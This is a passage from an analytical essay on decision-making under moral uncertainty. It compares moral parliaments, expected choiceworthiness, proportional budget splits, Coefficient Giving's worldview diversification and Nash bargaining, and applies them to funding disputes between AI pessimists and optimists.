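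The argument also depends on delegates keeping their promises. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, study actual group votes that involve chance. If a single ballot drawn at random decides the outcome, voters have no reason to name a compromise, even if it is everybody's close second choice. Letting people approve several options helps, but it invites free-riding. Suppose that factions of 55, 25 and 20 voters all approve a compromise, and that the rule draws one ballot and elects the most popular option on it. If the faction of 25 withdraws its approval, the compromise still wins when one of the other 75 ballots is drawn, but the faction's favourite now wins when one of its own is drawn. The other factions can reason in the same way, so the compromise may collapse. The remedy is to let voters make their approval conditional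 on the approval of others. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that deals hold, but a foundation that seated actual people from both camps would need a device like this, and might also struggle to get agreement on the rules. In an experiment with real participants, Heitzig and colleagues found that a sizeable share of people preferred their method to plurality voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule.

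Deciding by plurality protects a minority only if the negotiation has produced a compromise, a drawback that Newberry and Ord do not discuss. Suppose a laboratory must either release a model or hold it back, with no middle option, and the delegates split 60 to 40. The 40 vote for their preferred option because they believe it has a 40% chance of winning, but it is certain to lose.

Participants in the 2014 discussion had already found a stark version of this. One theory rates option A vastly worse than option B, while a slightly more probable theory rates A a tiny bit better. If this is the only decision, the parliament chooses A. The commenter who raised the case thought that accepting this result would be "pretty terrible" and preferred to count the strength of the delegates' preferences. Others suggested that delegates should bargain before they know which decisions will come up, or that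 the parliament should debate dummy bills so that the weaker side has something to trade. Both suggestions give the delegates more issues to bargain over, real or imagined. For a decision as large and nearly binary as releasing a dangerous model, it is hard to see what a dummy bill could offer the losing side that would be worth the concession.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord test the procedure on a case they call Kira's Dinner. Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most, the linguine next and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare counts only people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but gives clams negligible weight, and Animal Welfare counts people, pigs and clams. These three views permit only the option with the best total result. The fourth view, No Pork, forbids pork and is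 neutral about everything else.

| Dish | Human Welfare (40 seats) | Vertebrate Welfare (30 seats) | Animal Welfare (10 seats) | No Pork (20 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie, because Human Welfare has the most credence. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she probably orders the curry, depending on the numbers. Suppose she would enjoy the linguine 1 unit more than the curry. This is the only difference between the two dishes under views with 70% of her credence, and they are equal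 under No Pork, so the linguine starts 0.7 units ahead. The curry overtakes it if the linguine is more than 7 units worse under Animal Welfare, which has 10% of the credence. The pie does not come first as long as the pig's suffering and the ban on pork count heavily enough.

Newberry and Ord think the parliament would also choose the curry. The Animal Welfare delegates would try to persuade the others not to choose the linguine, everyone except Human Welfare would campaign against the pie, and nobody would strongly object to the curry. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example lacks the detail needed for a formal verdict.

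This prediction is doubtful if dinner is the only item on the agenda. Human Welfare's 40 delegates rank the curry last, so they would do worse with a guaranteed curry than with any lottery between the dishes. They have no reason to vote for it unless they get something on another motion in return. The mildness of their objection doesn't change this, because it is mild only in comparison with the other views' objections, and the parliament is meant to work without such comparisons.

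If those 40 delegates keep voting for the pie, the other 60 have to unite to stop it. The No Pork delegates do not care which of the other dishes wins, so Animal Welfare might recruit them for the curry. The count would then be 40 for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, and the pie would win although 60 delegates consider it wrong. They see no reason to combine their votes because they believe a lottery will decide, and the pie's chance in a lottery is 40% however they split. A LessWrong commenter had warned of this effect of the deception. A reply in the 2014 discussion suggested approval voting, in which delegates may support several options. If Kira's delegates approved every dish they considered permissible, the linguine would win with 50 approvals, the same result as choosing her favourite option.

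### How averaging misses compromises

Newberry and Ord's most original argument is geometric. Suppose that strict licensing for AI developers scores 10 with the pessimists and 1 with the optimists, having no rules scores 1 and 10, and a moderate rule scores 6 with both. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one worldview's score on each axis. Points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The policy with the highest average is the first point this line touches as it slides in from the top-right corner. In this example, the moderate rule wins only if the pessimists' weight lies between 4/9 and 5/9, or about 0.44 and 0.56. Outside that range, the line touches one of the two extreme policies first. If the moderate rule scored 5 with each side, it would lie below the line joining the two extremes, and no weights would select it. Changing the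 exchange rate between the camps' units would not help, because it only tilts the line.

A parliament can reach a compromise that averaging rejects. With 70 pessimists and 30 optimists, averaging picks strict licensing, which scores 7.3 against 6 for the moderate rule. If the delegates expect a lottery weighted by votes and vote for their favourites, the pessimists expect 7.3 units and the optimists 3.7. Suppose instead that all 30 optimists and 30 of the pessimists agree to vote for the moderate rule, while the other 40 pessimists vote for strict licensing. The pessimists now expect 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6 units and the optimists 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4, so both sides gain from the deal. The moderate rule wins with 60 votes. But the parliament enacts the plurality winner without holding a lottery, so the pessimists get 6 units, less than the 7.3 they would have expected without a deal.

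The argument is weaker for compromises that lie below the line between the two extremes. Newberry and Ord say that some versions of the parliament could choose one, but their preferred version would not do so in a one-off decision if the delegates care only about expected value. With equal seats, a lottery between the extremes is worth 5.5 units to each side, so neither would vote for a moderate rule worth 5. However the seats are divided, the lottery's expected result lies on that line, and any point below it is worse for at least one side. Delegates would accept such a compromise only if they disliked gambling or believed the vote followed a different rule.

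The geometric argument also assumes that a good compromise is better than a higher total, and there is some evidence that people share this intuition. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to choose between proposals affecting three equal groups. In one scenario, the first proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by 51 dollars for one group and 1 dollar for each of the others, the second cut it by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the others, and the third cut it by 51 dollars for everybody. The second has the highest sum of savings, 203 dollars against 153 for the third, but the third has the highest product, because a product falls sharply when any group gets very little. When the two calculations disagreed, between 116 and 165 of every 216 answers matched the product, depending on which charts participants saw, and only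 24 to 38 matched the sum. This supports Newberry and Ord's view of what a compromise should look like. However, the question asked for the "best compromise", which may have nudged people towards the even option, and all the participants were American adults judging between groups of people. Moore and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies within one person, but that the assumptions behind it may not.

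Averaging can let an improbable view with enormous stakes decide the outcome, a problem called *fanaticism*. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that must choose between two rooms. The robot assigns 99% credence to a utilitarian theory, which the vast majority of its stakeholders support and which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It assigns 1% credence to a theory of strict duties, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The averages are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in a theory that ranks the left room higher. Szabo and colleagues prove that this averaging method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, is maximally fanatical under their definition. A parliament would send the robot left by 99 votes to 1, because a theory's seats depend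 only on its credence.

Szabo and colleagues rank options by their weighted median, the middle score when each theory counts in proportion to its credence. They prove that this method, which involves no bargaining, is not fanatical at all. It is simpler than a parliament, but it still requires a common scale and gives a minority no way to win a decision that matters greatly to it by conceding others.

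### Cycles, sittings and the missing rule

The objection that Newberry and Ord treat as most serious comes from voting theory. Suppose that three worldviews hold a third of the seats each. The first ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament considers only two options at a time and the delegates have nothing else to trade, they cannot make a deal, so the parliament's choices run in a circle. This is the Condorcet paradox. A regulator that reviewed its policy one proposal at a time could move from C to B, then to A, then back to C, spending resources on each change and ending where it started.

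Newberry and Ord reply that this inconsistency may be nearly unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, excessively timid, or inconsistent across choices in this way. The reply is fair, since maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the inconsistency by accepting recklessness, but the parliament's defenders still have to manage the defect.

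The damage depends on how much the parliament considers at once. If it handles decisions separately, delegates cannot trade votes on matters they care little about for votes on matters they care about a great deal, and the resulting series of decisions can be worse than another by every worldview's standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows how this happens to someone who follows her favourite theory, the one she finds most probable. Suppose she is evenly divided between two theories and expects to read an argument that will raise one of them to 60%, but does not know which. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the strengthened theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. She will take the first option whichever theory is strengthened. If one particular theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so before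 she reads the argument, her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. The calculation is the same for the other theory, so on both her plan is worth less than the 4 she could have had.

Gustafsson extends the argument to several other methods that don't compare value across theories. A parliament that met only after she had read the argument would have the same problem. Sixty delegates would outvote forty, and there would be no other votes to trade. If the same parliament met beforehand, with 50 seats on each side, all 100 delegates would vote for the safe option in both cases. This matters for a funder who adjusts the seats of pessimists and optimists after every striking AI result and then holds a new session for each grant.

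Longer agendas reduce the problem, and a single sitting covering every decision in a lifetime would remove it, but nobody could work out what such a sitting would decide. Newberry and Ord admit this and rely on common sense about when to convene. Nash bargaining, a more formal method, has a similar difficulty, which its critics call the small-worlds problem. As a practical compromise, a funder could hold one sitting for a whole budget or a year's policy and fix in advance how the plan will respond to foreseeable news. This would avoid Gustafsson's trap only in the cases the funder foresaw.

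Newberry and Ord also concede that political theorists have not agreed on a best voting system for the model to borrow, and that specifying the ideal parliament may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. Their own framework shows how much the choice of rule matters. Following the favourite theory amounts to a parliament where the largest party has absolute power. Choosing the favourite option amounts to approval voting with no deals. Maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to delegates honestly scoring every option, with the highest total winning. In Kira's Dinner, these three parliaments have the same seats, but each orders a different dish. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) adopts a principle called Proportional Say, under which a theory's influence depends only on its credence, not on the scale of its values. The paper notes that several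 mathematical rules fit that description, so agreeing on the principle would not settle which rule to use.

In a forum discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that a delegate who could block something important might extort concessions from everyone else. Proportional chances voting limits this, because one delegate in a hundred controls only one percentage point of probability. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes software parliaments as a possible way to steer AI agents, but no guarantee of good behaviour. A group of forum users considering such parliaments could not find a way to stop a coalition from voting to design a successor that excluded the other members. The same could happen in a foundation if a majority of delegates voted to abolish the minority's seats. The obvious protection is to bar votes on the allocation of seats, although the forum group found it hard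 to define which proposals count as changing it.

Newberry and Ord's case partly survives these objections. The parliament prevents improbable worldviews from winning merely because the stakes would be enormous if they were true, and it can find compromises that averaging overlooks. Both advantages depend on conditions that their report leaves partly to the reader's judgement. The delegates need either several decisions on which to trade votes or a real middle option, they have to keep their promises, and the final count must not favour a group because its opponents split their votes. A funder dividing a large portfolio can often meet these conditions, but a government choosing between two policies often can't, in which case the side with more seats wins.

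Newberry and Ord also suggest that the parliament is easier to use than expected choiceworthiness, because people can readily imagine a debate. It is easier to start using, but Kira's Dinner shows that two careful people can imagine the same delegates and arrive at different dishes. Anyone using the method to settle a dispute between AI pessimists and optimists should therefore write down the seats, the options, each side's values and the voting rule before predicting the result. Otherwise their own sympathies may decide the imagined debate.

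## Splitting money between worldviews

A vote has to end in one decision, but a budget can be split, so a funder can give each worldview a share of the money and spend it as that worldview's adherents recommend. Under what Kaczmarek and colleagues call Proportionality, a decision-maker with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. A funder with 30% credence in the AI pessimists' worldview would spend 30% of her budget on the projects pessimists rate highest, whether they thought the stakes were modest or astronomical.

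### A donor between two charities

The rule's main illustration is a case called Torn Up. Jane intends to give away her fortune and finds two moral theories plausible. One tells her to fund deworming pills for distant children, and the other tells her to support local soup kitchens. She is sure it is wrong to do less good with a gift than she could, so she can't settle the matter by treating both charities as acceptable. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split her donations in proportion to her credences. They gather that many people agree, though they report no survey. They add that the split is attractive here because neither charity helps or hinders the other, and because both theories rate this decision as more important than the others Jane expects to face.

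Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a different answer. Suppose Jane has the same figures as the earlier donor who doubted only the facts, with 60% credence in the first theory, which favours deworming fivefold, and 40% in the second, which says the reverse. If she gives d% of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the sums are:

- first theory: 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d
- second theory: d + 5 × (100 − d) = 500 − 4d
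- expected choiceworthiness: 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Each percentage point that Jane moves to deworming adds 0.8 to the total, however much deworming already gets, so the total is highest when deworming gets everything. It is then 340, compared with 308 for a 60–40 split.

The answer can also change completely with a small shift in credence. With 51% credence in the first theory, Jane should give everything to deworming, and with 49%, everything to soup kitchens. The proportional rule would move only 2% of her money for the same shift.

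Diminishing returns can make the calculation favour a split, but rarely the proportional one. Suppose each theory values only its own charity, both theories measure good on a common scale, and every doubling of a charity's funds adds the same amount of good. The best split is then exactly 60–40. If a charity instead needs four times the money to do twice the good, the best split is about 69–31. Someone who thinks Jane should split her money 60–40 regardless of the returns needs another argument.

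### Shares as property

Lloyd takes his argument from economics. Every society has too few resources to satisfy everyone's wishes, and a common solution is to give people property and let them trade. If everyone is rational and well informed, trades happen only when both sides gain. Lloyd thinks moral doubt poses a similar problem. If the banker in his example, who is undecided between global health and future generations, had unlimited money, she could give both causes all they could use, and her doubt would not matter.

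In his *property rights theory*, the decision-maker imagines an owner for each moral theory who is certain that the theory is true. Each owner starts with a share of the resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and may spend it or trade with the other owners. The decision-maker then carries out the owners' combined choices. The banker's owners have nothing to trade, so she splits her donations 60–40, in line with her credences.

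Owners can hold time as well as money. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who must choose both a career and where to donate. On one theory, the world most needs people like her to do climate research, and on the other it most needs donations to global health. The global health owner can sell some of its share of Kathleen's working hours to the climate owner. Kathleen might then spend part of her career on climate research, spend the rest in a better-paid job, and give all her spare money to global health.

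Lloyd contrasts this with a method in which theories negotiate over the whole budget, and a lottery weighted by credence awards all of it if they fail to agree. Suppose the global health theory is risk-averse, so that it values 36% of the budget for certain as highly as a 60% chance of all of it. A standard bargaining formula then gives global health only half the money, despite its 60% credence. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less because it is risk-averse, and under his rule it keeps its full share.

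The market analogy supports trading better than it supports the starting shares. People can have a claim to property because they earned it or need it, but a moral theory cannot earn or need anything, so it is unclear why it should have a "fair share". The analogy fits better where the camps are people with a claim on the money, such as taxpayers or several donors to one fund. Lloyd also relies on intuition, reporting that his preference for a proportional split survives reflection far better when the doubt is moral than when it is factual. A single donor deciding between AI pessimists and optimists who share her values has factual doubts, so this distinction counts against the split.

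### Why Open Philanthropy diversified

Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, as an apparent example of Proportionality in practice. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, is the largest funding partner of Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's reasons for dividing its money overlap only partly with the philosophers'.

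In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, set out the reasons for splitting money between worldviews, beginning with a case against it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against caging hens could spare over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that were 25% better, a dollar would buy the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. The campaigns would then do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but no good if chickens do not suffer in a way that matters. The two causes would be equally good only if a human year were worth about 10,000 hen years, which would be a coincidence. One worldview is therefore probably a much better guide than the others, and a funder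 who cares only about expected good might back only her best guess.

Karnofsky diversified anyway, partly because he was so uncertain which worldview was best. Each worldview had been rejected by intelligent people who knew the arguments for it, and he could imagine any of them looking best after more thought. He also expected diminishing returns. In causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, giving each a tenth of the budget achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving everything to the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10. Concentrating the money achieves more here only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. That is a serious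 gap for AI, because people who expect an AI catastrophe and also count all future generations may think preventing it is better than the alternatives by that much.

The sum also needs a common scale. For worldviews without one, Karnofsky imagined people with different values negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew how much money each would have. They might agree that anyone who ended up far richer than the rest would fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. If returns diminish as he guessed, the rich person would lose about half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and the others would gain far more than they could have achieved alone. The agreement is hypothetical, and it would be less attractive if returns fell more slowly, because the rich person would give up more.

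Another reason was option value. A funder who keeps staff and contacts in several fields can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a possible example. The organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, when Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, was sceptical that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows. If the organisation had funded only Berger's original priorities, it might have missed this chance. But the letter covers its author's favourite successes, so it is weak evidence of how the average early grant turned out.

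Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving still tells smaller donors that focusing on one area can make sense. Under the proportional rule, however, Lloyd's banker should split her donations however little she earns. Small donors face the same doubts about incomparable values as large ones, but they seldom run into diminishing returns or need staff in several fields. This suggests that Coefficient Giving's case for diversifying depends heavily on its size.

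### Separate pools of capital

In 2018 Karnofsky proposed dividing the capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. One standard would be a grant's effect on the long-term future. Others would be its nearer-term benefits, either to humans alone or to both humans and animals. He argued that a single standard would in practice send nearly all the money to one worldview, and that the choice of standard could be arbitrary.

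The choice of unit can change what a funder should support, even when her opinions stay the same. Suppose she is evenly divided between valuing a chicken at a hundredth of a human and valuing it at a millionth. If she measures value in humans, the average worth of a chicken is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.000001, or about 0.005, so a human is worth about 200 chickens. If she measures value in chickens, the average worth of a human is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,050 chickens. If hen campaigns do more good than human health programs whenever a human is worth fewer than about 10,000 chickens, she should fund the hen campaigns under the first calculation and human health under the second.

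Karnofsky planned to size each pool by considering credence, how much was at stake on each worldview, what bargains the worldviews might have struck, and practical needs such as keeping expertise in science and policy. He expected to recommend at least half of all capital for the long-term future and about 10% for "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's recommendations. The 10% did not represent a probability. He thought that less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% clearly too much, and that something around 10% felt significant. Interested staff would write down their preferred allocations and discuss the differences, and the funders would make the final decision.

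The present policy, in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which focuses on unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which emphasises discoveries that build on one another
- Animal-Inclusive, which also counts the welfare of animals

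Coefficient Giving now justifies splitting money between worldviews mainly by incommensurability, the idea that some worldviews can't be compared on a shared scale. It calls this position controversial. It therefore allocates money according to how credible or well supported each worldview seems overall, though it says it has no precise formula. It accepts that this approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

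None of the four worldviews represents AI optimists. Concern about AI falls mainly under catastrophic risk, and someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible would see little point in that spending. The closest worldview to the optimists' is the one about scientific progress, but it concerns discovery in general. Within its AI work, Coefficient Giving diversifies and favours projects that look useful in many possible futures. Coefficient Giving's example is therefore good evidence about how to split money between causes, but much weaker evidence about how to split it between people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

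### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. At most about 16% of that came from its technical AI safety team, which gave $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. The share for all AI work was larger. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving gave $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together in 2024, and has given substantially more since. Its biosecurity team expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026, according to *Request for Proposals Biosecurity*.

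Global health has received the largest recent commitments. Coefficient Giving first set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Seven months later, in July, it raised this to $1 billion and described the increase as a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 it committed another $3.5 billion for 2027–2028 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). This brings the total to $4.5 billion over three years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. Of that total, $2 billion is for expanded work on malaria.

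If the shares followed credences, the July increase would imply that confidence in the global health worldview had risen sharply in seven months. The organisation gives other reasons. Reid says that Moskovitz and Tuna want to spend faster and that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years. It wants to fund good projects now, while saving a life still costs less, and to give charities time to grow. Part of the expected money depends on AI companies. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned share listings. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that relying on such forecasts is risky, because future funding depends on the value of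 volatile assets, what share of it goes to philanthropy soon, and what share of that goes to global health. The organisation thinks this funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

Practical limits also affect the AI share. Berger reports that by early 2025 the main constraints on technical AI safety were funding and talent, no longer a lack of useful research directions. This weakens Ngo's 2022 argument that extra money would change little because funders did not know how to spend it. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person to investigate AI grants, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Lloyd's imaginary owners divide working time as well as money. If a foundation divides only its money, there may be too few staff to spend a worldview's share.

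Coefficient Giving's allocations are therefore matters of judgement, influenced by the credibility of each worldview, the donors' wishes, forecasts of other people's giving, and the supply of staff and good projects. Yearly spending reveals little about the long-run division, because a funder might spend heavily on health first and on AI later. The figures therefore cannot show whether the long-term future will still get the half of all capital that Karnofsky expected in 2018.

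### Sempere's objection

Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* criticises giving each cause a fixed amount every year. The grants a funder makes and rejects imply an exchange rate between causes. If it funds a project worth 10 "green" units instead of an equally expensive one worth 2 "red" units, it must value a green unit at more than 0.2 red ones. If it also prefers 3 red units to 5 green ones, it must value a green unit at less than 0.6 red ones. Because projects change from year to year while the budgets stay fixed, the next year's choices may imply a range that doesn't overlap with the first.

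Suppose a funder gives $10 million a year to AI safety and the same amount to global health. The table shows what the last $1 million achieves in each cause, and the next $1 million would achieve about as much.

| | Last $1 million on AI safety | Last $1 million on global health |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 safety units | 2 health units |
| Year 2 | 2 safety units | 6 health units |

If the funder moves $1 million from health to safety in the first year, it gains 6 safety units and loses 2 health units. If it moves $1 million from safety to health in the second year, it loses 2 safety units and gains 6 health units. Over both years, each cause gains 4 units with the same total budget. This is a Pareto improvement because every worldview gains by its own standard. The funder doesn't have to decide how many safety units a health unit is worth.

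The gain comes from opportunities changing between the years. Within the first year alone, moving money to AI safety helps one worldview at the other's expense, and the two implied exchange rates would never conflict. Sempere's argument shows that fixed annual shares waste money when opportunities change, not that every division of a budget is wasteful.

Part of the waste disappears if each pool can save. In the example, the health pool could keep $1 million from the first year, spend it in the second, and gain 4 units on its own. The 2018 plan allowed this, since each pool could hold money back for better opportunities. Saving does not help the AI safety pool, because its best opportunities come first. It would need to borrow, so the full gain requires something like a loan between causes.

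Sempere accepts that trading would fix the flaw, but he considers it a hack and worries that the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary factors such as each side's negotiating skill. He would prefer the funder to ask directly how much it values progress in each cause, then equalise the value of the last dollar across causes and years. He admits that this is not yet possible, because he thinks estimation is fairly advanced in global health, nascent in animal welfare and very rudimentary for work on the long-term future. He thinks better estimates would cost under $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. But money may not be the main obstacle. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration barely narrowed the gap over AI catastrophe, and a good estimate of the value of AI safety would need to settle both that question and how much future generations count.

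Another defence of fixed budgets is that they help people plan. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that stable budgets let specialists choose grants without comparing each one with every option in every other cause. Grantees also find it easier to hire when their funding is steady. Moving money between causes every year would sacrifice some of these benefits, so it may not be worth doing for small gains.

Coefficient Giving now argues that no shared scale exists, but this does not address Sempere's objection, because the swap in the example needs no shared scale and both worldviews prefer the result. Accepting that the money will not do the most good by any single standard does not justify a plan that is worse by both worldviews' standards.

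Coefficient Giving's practice is more flexible than the simple version Sempere criticises. Berger describes a long-standing effort to equalise the return on the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", though some budget decisions between worldviews remain zero-sum. Within global health, Coefficient Giving set its original 2026 figure at $175 million partly to bring GiveWell's standard for funding roughly into line with its own. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that proceeds from one area of work will directly support another.

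### Safety for fallible funders

Defenders of worldview diversification also argue that human fallibility makes it risky to rely on one central calculation. People often cannot find the mistake in a persuasive argument, but ignoring unconventional arguments is also dangerous, since conventional opinion has tolerated slavery and factory farming. Dividing power among worldviews guards against both errors, because a worldview that a funder wrongly takes seriously gets only its own small share, and one wrongly dismissed as unconventional still gets something.

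The possibility of ordinary errors is not enough to justify the 60–40 split, unless Jane cares more about avoiding the worst result than about doing well on average. If her 60% credence in the first theory is sound, the split scores 308, while giving everything to deworming scores 340. If her credence should have been 40%, the split scores 292, while giving everything to deworming scores 260. The split is therefore 32 units worse if she is right and 32 units better if she is wrong, so it does better on average only if the mistake is more likely than not. If Jane believed that, she would change her credence.

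The case for a proportional split is stronger when the possible errors concern stakes. A calculation that chooses the worldview with the largest numbers will tend to choose one whose numbers are too large. If Jane mistakenly multiplied the soup kitchens' value by 1,000, she would give them everything under the calculation but still 40% under the proportional rule. Estimates of the value of preventing an AI catastrophe could be wrong by this much because they depend on how many people might live in the future. Critics reply that a careful calculation would include diminishing returns and so would spread the money anyway. Including diminishing returns protects against spending too much on projects with weak returns, but a worldview whose stakes are overestimated by a factor of 1,000 can still receive nearly all the money.

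Keeping separate shares is compatible with Sempere's swap. Exchanging money across years doesn't put either pool under the control of a central calculation, and neither pool can lose its whole share because of an error in the other's estimates. A funder worried about her own mistakes therefore has good reason to keep separate shares, but no reason to forbid trades between them.

### When one share undoes another

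Deworming and soup kitchens don't interfere with each other, but some causes do. Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example called Procreation. Jane is now evenly divided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is bad. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme, or bed nets against malaria. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to each. The result scores 10f − 10c + 3m on the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m on the second. An even split between fertility and contraception scores 5 − 5 = 0 on both theories, the same as if she had wasted the money. Spending everything on bed nets would score 3 on both.

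Each half of the money goes to the project that ranks highest under its own theory. Switching only one half to bed nets would be worse by the standards of that half's theory. Under the proportional rule, no one considers the two halves together. Lloyd's owners could avoid this outcome by signing a contract to fund bed nets, but the rule without trading does not include contracts.

AI policy contains similar conflicts. Pessimists might spend their share lobbying for strict licences while optimists lobby against them, or pessimists might fund research on slowing AI development while optimists fund efforts to speed it up. The problem can be worse when a resource works only if it is kept whole, as in another of their cases, where half-blocking each of two flooding mineshafts kills every animal in both. Unequal shares reduce the waste but do not remove it. If a funder split a lobbying budget 70/30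 between the two sides, and their campaigns were equally effective per dollar, 60% of the money would cancel out. Both camps would do better if that 60% went to something they both valued, such as research into how dangerous AI systems are.

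## Nash bargaining between worldviews

In Procreation, a contract between Jane's two theories would stop them from wasting her money. But there are often many contracts that both would prefer to having none, so Jane needs a way to choose among them. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for this in 1950, and economists still use it widely. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied it to moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Kaczmarek and colleagues later combined it with proportional shares in what they call the *moral marketplace*.

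### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of the parties, a set of options, a scale for each party that measures how good every option is by that party's own standards, and a *fallback*, or disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. For a firm and a union, the fallback is a real event, such as a strike. Disagreement between two worldviews competing for one person's money has no such outcome, so the decision-maker has to stipulate a fallback.

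In this invented example, a funder has a budget of 100 to spend on safety research (S), faster deployment of AI systems (D), or shared security testing (C), which both camps find useful. The table shows how much each camp values a unit of money spent on each option.

| | S | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists (credence 0.25) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Optimists (credence 0.75) | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose the fallback is for each worldview to spend its own share on its favourite cause. Then 25 goes to S and 75 to D, which is worth 250 to the pessimists and 750 to the optimists. If each side instead moves one unit from its favourite cause to testing, each loses 10 and gains 16. They can repeat this swap until nothing is left for S. That puts 50 into testing and 50 into D, and each side is 150 better off than under the fallback.

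From there, their interests diverge. Each further unit moved from D to C raises the pessimists' payoff by 8 and lowers the optimists' by 2. The optimists would still accept spending the whole budget on testing, which is worth 800 to them, because their fallback is worth only 750. The pessimists would accept as little as 31 for testing, with the rest going to deployment. This leaves a wide range of possible deals.

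Nash looked for a rule that would meet four conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one party's values by the same positive number does not change the agreement.
- Pareto optimality: no available option is better than the agreement for one party and at least as good for the others.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions end up equally well off.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

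Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the option *a* that makes the product of their gains over the fallback as large as possible:

(u₁(a) − d₁) × (u₂(a) − d₂)

Here u₁(a) is the value of option *a* to the first party, and d₁ is the value of the fallback to that party. If x units go to testing and the rest to deployment, the pessimists gain 8x − 250 and the optimists gain 250 − 2x. The product of these gains is largest when x is about 78, so the funder spends about 78 units on testing and 22 on deployment.

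Multiplying the gains together favours outcomes where they are even, as the survey about medical costs illustrated. In the budget, the pessimists gain 375 and the optimists 94, but these figures are on different scales, so comparing them directly doesn't show whether the gains are even.

### Credences as exponents

Nash's rule treats the parties as equals, and a funder who finds one worldview three times as credible as another may not want that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore use a weighted version, which raises each worldview's gain to the power of the credence in it:

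∏ᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

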